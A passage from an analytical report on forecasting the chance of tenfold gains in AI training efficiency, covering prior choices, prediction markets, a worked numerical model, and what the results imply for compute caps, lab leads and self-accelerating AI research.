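Lindy's law uses only the time since the last event. The standard alternative uses the number of events, $k$, in a fixed period of $T$ years. It also assumes a constant unknown rate, but starts from a weak prior, meaning an initial guess that the data can easily outweigh. With the common choice of a prior proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, known as the Jeffreys prior, the chance of at least one event in the next $s$ years is

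$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+s}\right)^{k+0.5}$$

The extra 0.5 acts like half an imaginary event added to the record, which stops the estimate from falling to zero when nothing has happened yet. For the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, the formula gives:

| Breakthroughs counted | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 37% | 55% |
| 2 | 38% | 53% | 74% |
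| 3 | 49% | 66% | 85% |

If the transformer is the only event that counts, the three-year figure matches Alexander's 25 percent, but only by coincidence. His method amounts to measuring time from the transformer, leaving the transformer out of the count, and adding one imaginary event. If he added half an event instead, his three-year chance would be 13 percent and his median wait 27 years.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend adding one whole event to the observed count when the observation period is fixed. Their version is meant to fix a flaw in Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula for the chance of success on the next trial, whose estimates depend on how time is divided into trials. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade if the decade is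 one trial, but 48 percent if each year is a trial. Sevilla and Erdil's version gives 50 percent regardless of how finely the time is divided.

With one breakthrough in 14 years, adding a whole event to the count raises the five-year chance from 37 to 46 percent, and adding none lowers it to 26 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule overestimates the chance when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. For large earthquakes in Chile, they could compare an estimate based on three recent events (62 percent by 2030) with one based on 14 events since 1906 (56 percent), but AI has no comparable older record.

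Forecasters can borrow a record from another field, but the result depends on which field they choose. The integer-programming solvers that Bixby tested had one tenfold step in about 25 years. Pooling that record with the transformer gives two events in 39 years and a five-year chance of 26 percent. Whether this is a better estimate than the 37 percent obtained without the solvers depends on whether AI training resembles mature software whose central method was never replaced.

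### What counts as a breakthrough

The choice of events matters even more than the choice of prior. Under this report's definition, a single method with at least a tenfold gain at the largest scale in use, the transformer is the only clear case. Three others are arguable:

- **Training models to reason** gives roughly a tenfold gain with longer thinking included, but about threefold without it.
- **The Chinchilla correction** was worth 3.7-fold at 2023 compute.
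- **Mixture-of-experts** has estimates ranging from 1.7-fold to over 40-fold.

Someone who counts the transformer and any two of these gets a 66 percent chance of another tenfold gain in the next five years. A forecaster who is unsure of the count can take a weighted average of the results. A weight of 60 percent on a count of one, 30 percent on two and 10 percent on three gives 45 percent. The weights are a matter of judgement, but averaging is better than treating one count as certain.

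A gain that is large now may also have looked small when the method was new. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold advantage for the transformer over the LSTM in their smallest comparison, but they estimate an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute and 352-fold at 2023 compute. A forecaster who looked for tenfold gains using only very small models would have missed the transformer. Having counted no such gains, the forecaster would have estimated a 14 percent chance of one in the next five years, instead of 37 percent.

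Mixture-of-experts may be a similar case. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that its gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and grows by 25 to 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain would then pass tenfold at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and several current models used more compute than that. If this is right, a second breakthrough has already happened, but it has no obvious date because most leading labs adopted the design years after its publication.

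Today's counts of tenfold gains therefore probably miss some recent methods whose gains are still growing. A forecaster should also decide whether the question is about publishing a method or using it at scale. If adoption always took two years, the chance of a tenfold gain reaching large models by 2031 would depend on methods published between 2024 and 2029, some of which already exist.

The estimate also depends on the start date. Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting the first event if the period was chosen to begin with it. The 2012 start comes from AlexNet's contest victory, so AlexNet shouldn't count. If we start in 1967, with the multi-layer perceptron on Alexander's list, and count deep learning and the transformer, we get two events in 59 years and a five-year chance of only 18 percent. But both events came after 2009, which suggests the rate hasn't been constant.

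### Whether breakthroughs are becoming more frequent

Alexander expects that having more researchers will speed up breakthroughs about as much as harder problems delay them, so the time between breakthroughs will stay roughly constant. He thinks they may come sooner in AI because the field's workforce has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon add to it, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

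In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that ideas do get harder to find. They estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

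The count-based formula can include both effects if $T$ and $T+s$ measure accumulated research effort, adjusted for difficulty, instead of years. Suppose, to take a made-up figure, that research effort in AI grows 20 percent a year throughout, and only the transformer counts:

| Yearly growth in the effort needed per breakthrough | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 7% | 64% |
| 20% | 37% |
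| 30% | 20% |

At 20 percent the two effects cancel, as Alexander supposes, so the estimate is the same as when counting years. Nobody has measured how quickly breakthroughs in AI get harder to find, so the adjustment could raise or lower the estimate. Kortum's model gives some reason to expect a small adjustment. If a breakthrough has to beat everything found so far, steady growth in total research effort produces breakthroughs at a constant rate.

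A 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2036 using only the resources put into AI research and the lack of success so far. The estimate was 4 percent with a clock that counted calendar years, 8 percent with one that counted growth in total researcher-years, and 15 percent with one that counted growth in training compute. The last two were higher because the report forecast rapid growth in both researchers and compute. For a tenfold gain in training efficiency, a compute clock changes the estimate only if compute grows faster or slower than it has since 2012.

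Growth in compute should also make tenfold gains more frequent. Labs can test more methods at large scale, and existing methods whose gains grow with scale can pass the tenfold mark.

Automated research should also raise the chance, but it is hard to say by how much. If AI agents become as good at inventing methods as they already are at tuning them, an estimate based on the past 14 years could be far too low.

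Each gain leaves less room for another, because no method can cut compute below the minimum a task requires. Byrnes's comparison with the brain suggests that a factor of a thousand or more may remain, enough for several tenfold gains. A more immediate obstacle is that a new method, with little tuning, has to beat a transformer that thousands of people have refined.

The reasons to adjust upward seem somewhat stronger than the reasons to adjust downward, mainly because of automated research. But the size of each adjustment is so uncertain that the unadjusted 37 percent is still a sensible starting point for a forecaster who counts only the transformer.

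### Published forecasts about a successor

Nobody seems to have published a survey of researchers on the chance of a tenfold gain in training efficiency. The closest forecasts are about whether the transformer will remain the leading architecture, but labs could replace it for a much smaller gain.

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked this question twice. In *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which closed in December 2025, 65 forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that models derived from the transformer would still lead in language modelling, and those models did. The later question is whether transformers will still lead on 1 January 2027. Forecasters put the chance at 72 percent in October 2024, 90 percent during 2025 and 98 percent by late that year. Much of the rise reflects the approaching deadline.

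Traders on Manifold have been less confident:

| Question | Date of estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer-like model leads most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | April 2026 | 64% |
| The most capable multimodal model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | October 2025 | 63% |
| Transformers lose their dominance in deep learning before 2028 | February 2026 | 16% |
| The best AI is recognisably a 2024-style transformer language model in January 2027 | November 2025 | 80% |
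| The same, in January 2030 | November 2025 | 52% |

The second row comes from Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* and the third from its *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* The market in the first row had 129 traders, but the others had ten or fewer each, so their prices reflect little more than a few people's opinions. The markets' forecasts also differ, partly because each market uses its own test for what still counts as a transformer.

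Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs*, the source of the last two rows, is the most useful because it covers two dates. If the best system still fits the description in January 2027, the prices imply a 35 percent chance that it no longer will three years later. The count-based estimate of a tenfold gain over three years is 25 percent. The market's figure may be higher because gradual changes could also produce a best system that no longer fits the description.

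Experts' public statements are even harder to turn into probabilities. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would bring as big a gain as the transformer did over the LSTM, and suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's earlier confidence. But Altman gave no date, and someone could believe such an architecture exists while expecting it to take decades to find. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey with the same limitation. In it, 76 percent of researchers thought language models were unlikely or very unlikely to reach human-level AI. This implies that they think something else is needed, but it doesn't indicate how soon anyone will find it.

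## Putting breakthroughs into a numerical forecast

To predict how far the training compute needed for a given result will fall, a forecaster has to combine the chance of a tenfold gain with the smaller improvements that arrive almost every year. The four main ways to do this can produce the same average pace but very different odds of a sudden fall.

| Structure | What it captures | What it hides |
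|---|---|---|
| One fixed growth rate | The average pace | All uncertainty |
| An uncertain but constant rate | How poorly anyone knows the pace | Jumps, and good and bad years |
| Random arrivals of gains of different sizes | Luck, jumps and long gaps | Doubt about the arrival rates, and links between gains |
| Scenarios with and without a new approach | A lasting change in the pace | When the change comes, and where the weights come from |

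### Uncertainty about the rate and about luck

Uncertainty about a constant annual rate of progress compounds quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, subtracts what extra compute would explain, and attributes the rest to algorithms. It estimates 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9 to 37. If the rate stayed constant for five years, that interval would imply a total gain of between 28-fold and 70 million-fold.

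Luck accumulates more slowly, because good and bad years partly cancel. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year adds the average change plus a random shock that never fades. If the shocks have a standard deviation of $K$ and the forecaster estimated the average from $m$ years of data, the variance of the forecast error after $\tau$ years is roughly

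$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulated shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ term from error in the estimated rate. With ten years of data, accumulated shocks supply two thirds of the variance in a five-year forecast. The two terms are equal in a ten-year forecast, and error in the rate contributes more in longer ones.

Farmer and Lafond tested this approach on 53 technologies by making thousands of forecasts from past dates. It worked well, and they found little evidence that the errors had heavy tails. This supports simple extrapolation, but most of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals, and all had already shown clear improvement.

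### What existing forecasts use

According to Epoch AI's summary, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, known as Bio Anchors, assumed that efficiency would double at fixed rates, every two to three years, up to a cap. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* instead draw uncertain parameters at random and make the pace of progress depend on research effort. Open Philanthropy's 2021 report treats the arrival of human-level AI itself as a random event.

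Forecasters often account for new approaches only through judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, wonders whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope. In his own forecast, he keeps the model's median date and widens the range in both directions. This is reasonable, but readers can't tell from the range how much of the widening is due to breakthroughs.

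*From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict and focuses on how current methods might evolve. But a numerical forecast that leaves out paradigm shifts gives them a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

Separate scenarios are useful when a new approach would provide another route to the same goal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky argued this way against Cotra's median date in the 2050s. He expected AI sooner because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else first. If current methods have a 50 percent chance of reaching a goal by some date, and a new approach has an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 percent. But if a new approach would only continue the old trend, as Scott Alexander expects,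 both scenarios have the same growth rate, so separating them doesn't change the forecast.

### A worked example

The rates in this example are illustrative. The gain sizes are those Amodei described, and one tenfold gain per decade is close to the estimate from counting only the transformer. For gains with a base-10 log-gain of $\ell$ that arrive independently $\lambda$ times a year, the average yearly contribution is $\lambda\ell$ and the variance is $\lambda\ell^2$:

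| Gain | Arrivals a year | Average log-gain a year | Variance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 3 | 0.238 | 0.019 |
| 2× | 0.6 | 0.181 | 0.054 |
| 10× | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Total | | 0.518 | 0.173 |

The average pace is $10^{0.518}$, or about 3.3-fold a year. Tenfold gains account for 19 percent of the average log-gain but 58 percent of the variance, because the variance depends on squared log-gains, which give large gains more weight.

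Over five years, the expected number of tenfold gains is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$$

The smaller gains alone typically multiply to about 120-fold. With one tenfold gain, the typical total is about 1,200-fold. A fixed rate of 3.3-fold a year would give a forecast of 390-fold, which lies between the two and is typical of neither. Across all possible histories, the median total is about 300-fold, and 80 percent of the totals fall between about 30-fold and 7,000-fold.

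This range is very wide, but it is in line with other fast-moving technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress tends to be noisier. If their fitted line continued to a pace of 3.3-fold a year, one standard deviation would be a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the 2.6 in the example. That pace is beyond the range of their data, since the fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year.

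### Which assumptions move the median

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the approximate total gain after five years:

| Version | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300× | 7,000× |
| Breakthrough sizes have a heavy tail | 350× | 30,000× |
| Breakthroughs take effect after two years | 200× | 3,000× |
| Breakthrough gains grow with compute | 380× | 40,000× |
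| All arrival rates grow 10% a year | 1,600× | 50,000× |

If breakthrough sizes follow a heavy-tailed power law that starts at tenfold and has an exponent of 1, half of breakthroughs exceed 20-fold, one in ten exceeds 100-fold and one in a hundred exceeds 1,000-fold. The forecast's median hardly changes, because 61 percent of histories contain no breakthrough, but its 90th percentile rises about fourfold. Uncertainty about the arrival rate also mainly affects the tail. If the forecaster replaces the fixed rate of 0.1 a year with the estimate based on the transformer alone, the chance of at least one breakthrough falls from 39 to 37 percent, but the chance of two or more rises from 9 to 12 percent.

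If a breakthrough has no effect for two years and then its full effect, only those found in the next three years count towards a five-year forecast. The chance that at least one takes effect within the five years falls to 26 percent. (Gradual, S-shaped adoption would make this cut-off less sharp.) But this figure assumes that no breakthrough from the past two years is still on its way into large models. If forecasters know nothing about recent inventions, those already on their way make up for the ones that will arrive too late, and the chance is the same as without a delay. The delay also matters less over longer periods, lowering the ten-year chance from 63 to 55 percent.

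**Growth with compute.** Suppose a new method starts with a tenfold gain, which then grows 1.64-fold a year as compute increases, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. A breakthrough halfway through the five years would then give a gain of about 34-fold by the end. Allowing for this growth again leaves most histories unchanged and lengthens the tail.

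If today's training recipe is the reference algorithm, the same adjustment should not apply to methods already in use. Gundlach and colleagues point out that two well-known forecasts, the *AI 2027* scenario and Epoch AI's GATE model, assume smooth exponential gains regardless of the amount of compute.

If research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find, all three kinds of gain might arrive 10 percent more often each year. Over five years, that would produce about 28 percent more gains of each size and raise the median about fivefold. This is by far the largest effect on the median, because extra small gains occur in nearly every history. If only tenfold gains became more frequent, the chance of at least one would rise from 39 to 47 percent, and the median would change much less.

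Effort might also grow because better AI does more of the research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which AI has fully automated its own development and each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. With the paper's illustrative settings, progress becomes infinite in a finite time. The model no longer describes reality at that runaway point, but it still shows how the size of each improvement affects the timing. The paper's formulas imply that with 1.1-fold improvements, the runaway point comes after about 17 months, give or take 2. With tenfold improvements at the same initial average pace, it comes after 25 months on average, give or take 16. The chance that it comes within a year is about 20 percent with tenfold improvements and about 1 percent with 1.1-fold improvements. Larger steps therefore make both very early and very late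 dates more likely.

Li and colleagues also show that growth never reaches this runaway point if there is any fixed delay between an improvement and the faster research it brings, although growth can still be faster than exponential. So when improvements feed back into research, a delay can change the shape of the forecast, rather than only postponing gains as it does in the five-year example.

### Counting the same breakthrough twice

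A common mistake is to estimate a trend from a period that included breakthroughs and then add future breakthroughs on top, which counts breakthroughs twice. In the worked example, the average of 3.3-fold a year already includes the tenfold gains, while the trend for the smaller gains alone is 2.6-fold a year. Extrapolating the 3.3-fold average and then adding a tenfold gain every ten years on average would raise the central five-year figure from 390-fold to about 1,200-fold.

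Correcting for this in the real record is harder because researchers disagree about the size of past breakthroughs, and a larger estimate for the last breakthrough means a slower background trend. The 22,000-fold total from the 2024 study of language models is about threefold a year over nine years. Removing that study's 9.6-fold estimate for the transformer leaves 2.4-fold a year. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the total of 3,360-fold over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, and removing the transformer's 352-fold gain leaves only 1.2-fold a year.

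The opposite mistake is to assume that the trend covers every possible new method. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander considers the argument that a new paradigm is only a more efficient way of doing something already possible. For example, a computer could in principle play Go by searching every sequence of moves, so a practical Go program is an efficiency gain. Cotra's model already had a term for such gains. The argument classifies breakthroughs correctly, but the term covers a future breakthrough only if the rate of improvement it assumes is high enough to include one. Cotra kept steady improvement separate from the chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossibly expensive model feasible. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model gave too low a chance of transformative AI in the long run, because by then the field would probably have found other ways to build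 it.

### Mistaking a quiet decade for a safe one

If tenfold gains arrive once a decade on average, a given decade has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Over 30 years, that chance falls to 5 percent. A decade without a tenfold gain is therefore only weak evidence that such breakthroughs are rarer than this.

A smooth record also makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose a forecaster applied Farmer and Lafond's formula to ten years in which the 1.2-fold and twofold gains arrived at their usual rates but no breakthroughs occurred. The five-year forecast would be about 120-fold, with a 90th percentile of roughly 1,100-fold, compared with 7,000-fold in the full example. The missing breakthroughs lower both the estimated pace and the estimated variation, so the central forecast is too low and the error bars are too narrow.

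### How to check the forecast

A single outcome can't show whether a 39 percent forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 39 percent chance of a tenfold gain within five years, and another gives 5 percent. If no such gain arrives, which both consider more likely, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.6. If one does arrive, it is strong evidence for the first forecaster, shifting the odds by a factor of nearly 8.

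Hindcasting provides more tests. A forecaster can make forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and count how often the results fall inside the predicted ranges. An 80 percent range should contain about 80 percent of the results. Farmer and Lafond pooled records from many technologies because most were too short to test alone, and records of chess programs and integer-programming solvers could be pooled to test forecasts of algorithmic progress. Overlapping forecasts from one technology are not independent, though, so a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

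It also helps to publish the inputs separately, as Cotra did. Astral Codex Ten traces most of Bio Anchors' error to one of them. Cotra expected efficiency to improve about 30 percent a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it improved threefold a year. She had said she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. After Tom Davidson extended her model, the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the extended version, and its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Because the inputs were separate, it was easy to see that the error could be explained without a breakthrough. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this one.

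Other people can forecast the same inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) reports that experienced forecasters in a tournament gave quite different figures from Cotra's for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can score such forecasts years before anyone learns whether the final date was right.

For the inputs in the worked example, useful checks include:

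- **The overall pace.** Ho and colleagues identify the first model to reach a given level of capability, then look for later models that reach it with less compute. One year of this can't distinguish 2.6-fold from 3.3-fold progress, since luck with the smaller gains alone varies the yearly figure by a factor of about 1.9.
- **The sizes of gains.** Ablations at several scales can show whether the largest new methods are growing more valuable with compute.
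- **The arrival rate.** Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell a constant rate from an accelerating one. For 1.2-fold improvements and a 5 percent error rate, their formula gives about 19. That assumes the observer knows the initial rate, the size of the possible acceleration and the date of every improvement, which nobody outside a lab does.

A forecast about breakthroughs also needs a precise question, one that specifies the reference algorithm, the amount of compute, the performance target and whether better data counts. The Metaculus question about the transformer's lead, due to resolve on 2 January 2027, won't settle whether anyone found a tenfold gain. Because leading labs rarely publish ablations at full scale, the forecaster should decide beforehand who will judge the answer and what happens if the evidence stays private.

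## What each view implies for compute limits and for a leading lab

Governments that want to restrain AI could cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. The way algorithmic progress arrives affects how long such a cap would work, how far one lab could pull ahead of its rivals, and how quickly AI research could speed itself up without more chips.

### Caps on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *How to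 Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three other proposals whose bans start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

If gains are steady and scale-invariant, a fixed cap weakens every year. The treaty's drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The largest runs now use about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained at the 10²⁴ cap would match them in

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

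Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but after four years it would be close to 10²² FLOP, and they would have to track much smaller groups of chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

Forethought argues that such research bans are less necessary if gains depend on scale, because a cap then also holds back the methods. The next table shows how much the assumed pace matters:

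| Assumed progress under the cap | Yearly gain | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to match 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 2 years |
| The treaty's assumption | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× | 7 years |
| The same, without the transformer | 1.13× | 39 years |

The last row leaves out most gains from data and from training models to reason, which makes it a weaker guide even though labs already have the transformer. Small-model experiments that held compute fixed found faster progress. Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold a year from better data and recipes together. At that rate, closing the gap would take 10 years. At the NanoGPT speedrun's 2.4-fold a year, it would take about five. A cap might also redirect research towards small runs. So a cap might last somewhat longer than the treaty's drafters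 assume, but 39 years is very optimistic.

A cap on training may also do little to stop discoveries. Barnett earlier compared possible caps with the compute used to develop past innovations, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For example, the treaty would not have required approval for any of the experiments in the original transformer paper. This is compatible with Forethought's argument, because researchers could discover a method under a cap without getting most of its benefit. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop innovations is growing. If the trend continues, the median for innovations that need substantial compute will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow discovery too.

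If progress comes from rare changes of method, a compute cap could hold for years and then fail suddenly. A tenfold gain that worked below the cap would equal about two years of progress at threefold per year. Regulators can't plan for when such a gain will arrive, but they could allow for it by setting the cap ten times lower than seems necessary. *The Closing Window* classes a new, more efficient approach as almost impossible to reverse. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that big architectural jumps have rarely worked far below the compute of the largest models. The transformer supports this reply, since its advantage was smallest in small models.

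### Raising compute while holding back new methods

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite policy, which it calls Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. The United States and China would restrain algorithmic progress but let compute keep growing. The largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. One reason to prefer growth in compute is safety, because developers could use very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read.

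Forethought expects this to fail if gains depend on scale, because larger training runs make good methods easier to notice. Suppose a method has no advantage at 10²⁶ FLOP, but its gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did. At 10³² FLOP its gain would be

$$\left(10^{6}\right)^{0.35} \approx 130$$

Even a careless test would reveal a gain that large. More compute could also make entirely new kinds of method worth trying.

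This is a good argument against hoping that nobody finds the methods, but Plan A doesn't depend on that. Companies could still do research as long as they published it, and the participating governments would decide which methods to ban. The more serious problem is that the deal could break down after compute and banned methods had accumulated. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the list of known but banned methods grew too. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. Progress that would take a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

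Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centres if it detects cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return.

Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be very hard politically. Governments would also favour scale-dependent methods, which secret projects with few chips couldn't use. But a hardware freeze rewards research into methods for small training runs, the kind a secret project could use most easily. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks heavy limits on compute supply could buy 15 to 30 years even if research continued. Nobody can check that figure without knowing how much compute superintelligence requires.

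### How far one lab could pull ahead

As Hanson pointed out, very lumpy progress could let one team's discovery put it far ahead of everyone else. A rough calculation shows how much the size of the discovery matters. Suppose every lab's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold, so that the two together multiply by 15. If one lab then finds an extra gain of $G$ that nobody copies, its rivals reach its current level after $\ln G / \ln 15$ years:

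| Extra gain | Lead |
|---|---|
| 1.2× | 3.5 weeks |
| 2× | 3 months |
| 10× | 10 months |
| 1,000× | 2.6 years |

A tenfold breakthrough would therefore put a lab most of a year ahead, but only until its rivals copied the method. After OpenAI released o1, other leading developers took four to seven months to release their own reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that DeepSeek may have got close to o1 so quickly partly through distillation, which doesn't require knowing a rival's methods.

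People also take methods with them when they change jobs. The transformer was the most important single advance in language models, but it did not give Google a lasting lead. Google published it, and all eight of its inventors had left the company by 2023.

Simultaneous discovery is more likely if methods become noticeable only at a certain scale, because several labs may reach that scale at about the same time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lab with twice as much compute as its closest rival reaches each new scale only five months earlier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American labs stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so America's lead is short even with all its advantages combined.

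*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers would catch up more slowly if leading companies kept their best methods private, but would still catch up eventually as long as some progress continued to be shared. Catching up could take too long to help a company competing for customers this year.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude instead from scale-dependence that new methods have helped large developers far more than small ones. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023's compute but perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that they expect from a decade of Moore's law. Measured by loss, however, the transformer added only modestly to the advantage of having more compute. On their fitted curves, having 100 times more compute than a rival reduces the avoidable part of the loss by 27 percent if both use LSTMs,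 and by 35 percent if both use modern transformers.

Every developer with a large budget has this advantage, so it separates the leading group from everyone else more than the leader from its closest rivals. It also limits copying, since a small company that learns a scale-dependent method can't get most of its benefit.

### Self-accelerating research on fixed hardware

Even a ten-month lead could be decisive if AI systems were rapidly improving the methods used to train their successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen without new chips. Once AI can do all AI research, each improvement makes the AI better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. Limited compute for experiments and months-long training runs would slow the process, but better methods also reduce the compute needed for experiments and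 training.

Progress speeds up only if better AI helps research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times 6.5 \times u > 1$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Epoch AI's capability index rises 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and each point raises research productivity by a proportion $u$. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so each point must raise productivity by at least 15 percent.

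They estimate that each one-point rise has recently increased the boost from AI by about 9 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost after a rise of about 16 points, and $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so research seems to be below the threshold, though the benefit per point is probably growing.

Putting other rates of algorithmic progress into the same formula gives very different thresholds:

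| Yearly algorithmic progress | Required productivity increase per point |
|---|---|
| 10× | 7% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 1.9× | 26% |
| 1.13× | 140% |

At tenfold progress, the 9 percent estimate would already be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

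The bottom two rows give the estimates with compute held fixed, and they show why scale-dependence could slow progress. If much of the measured progress came from using more compute with the same methods, past research was less productive than it looks. That source of progress disappears on fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable. Raising $A$ further has no effect without more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress itself depends on investment in compute, which rules out runaway progress on fixed hardware.

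Limited compute might not slow progress if AI researchers find methods that work well in small runs, or improve training data and practice problems without needing larger models. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho concludes that compute will probably be a strong bottleneck, but he still gives a 100,000-fold software gain in a year roughly a 15 percent chance.

Research could also speed up briefly and then stall. Current agents are better at tuning than at inventing methods. If training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, then even eliminating that part's compute would only halve the total.

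If a new approach of the kind Byrnes expects were found, compute limits would barely slow development. If a system needed only 10²² FLOP to train, the compute in one of today's largest runs would be enough for 10,000 full-size attempts. The proposed treaty would not require approval for any run below 10²² FLOP, so the discovery would also undermine the treaty's cap. But if Greenblatt is right that early versions would need large clusters, compute limits could still slow the first stage of development.

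Scale-dependence can also make runaway progress more likely. Forethought's reason is that the past is a worse guide if each scale of compute has its own useful methods. AI researchers working with 10³² FLOP might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷, and nobody knows how many there are or how much they would help. Ho and colleagues make the related point that scale-dependent methods could improve capability much more at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. If so, governments that froze hardware at today's scale would leave automated researchers less to discover than if they froze it after another decade of growth.
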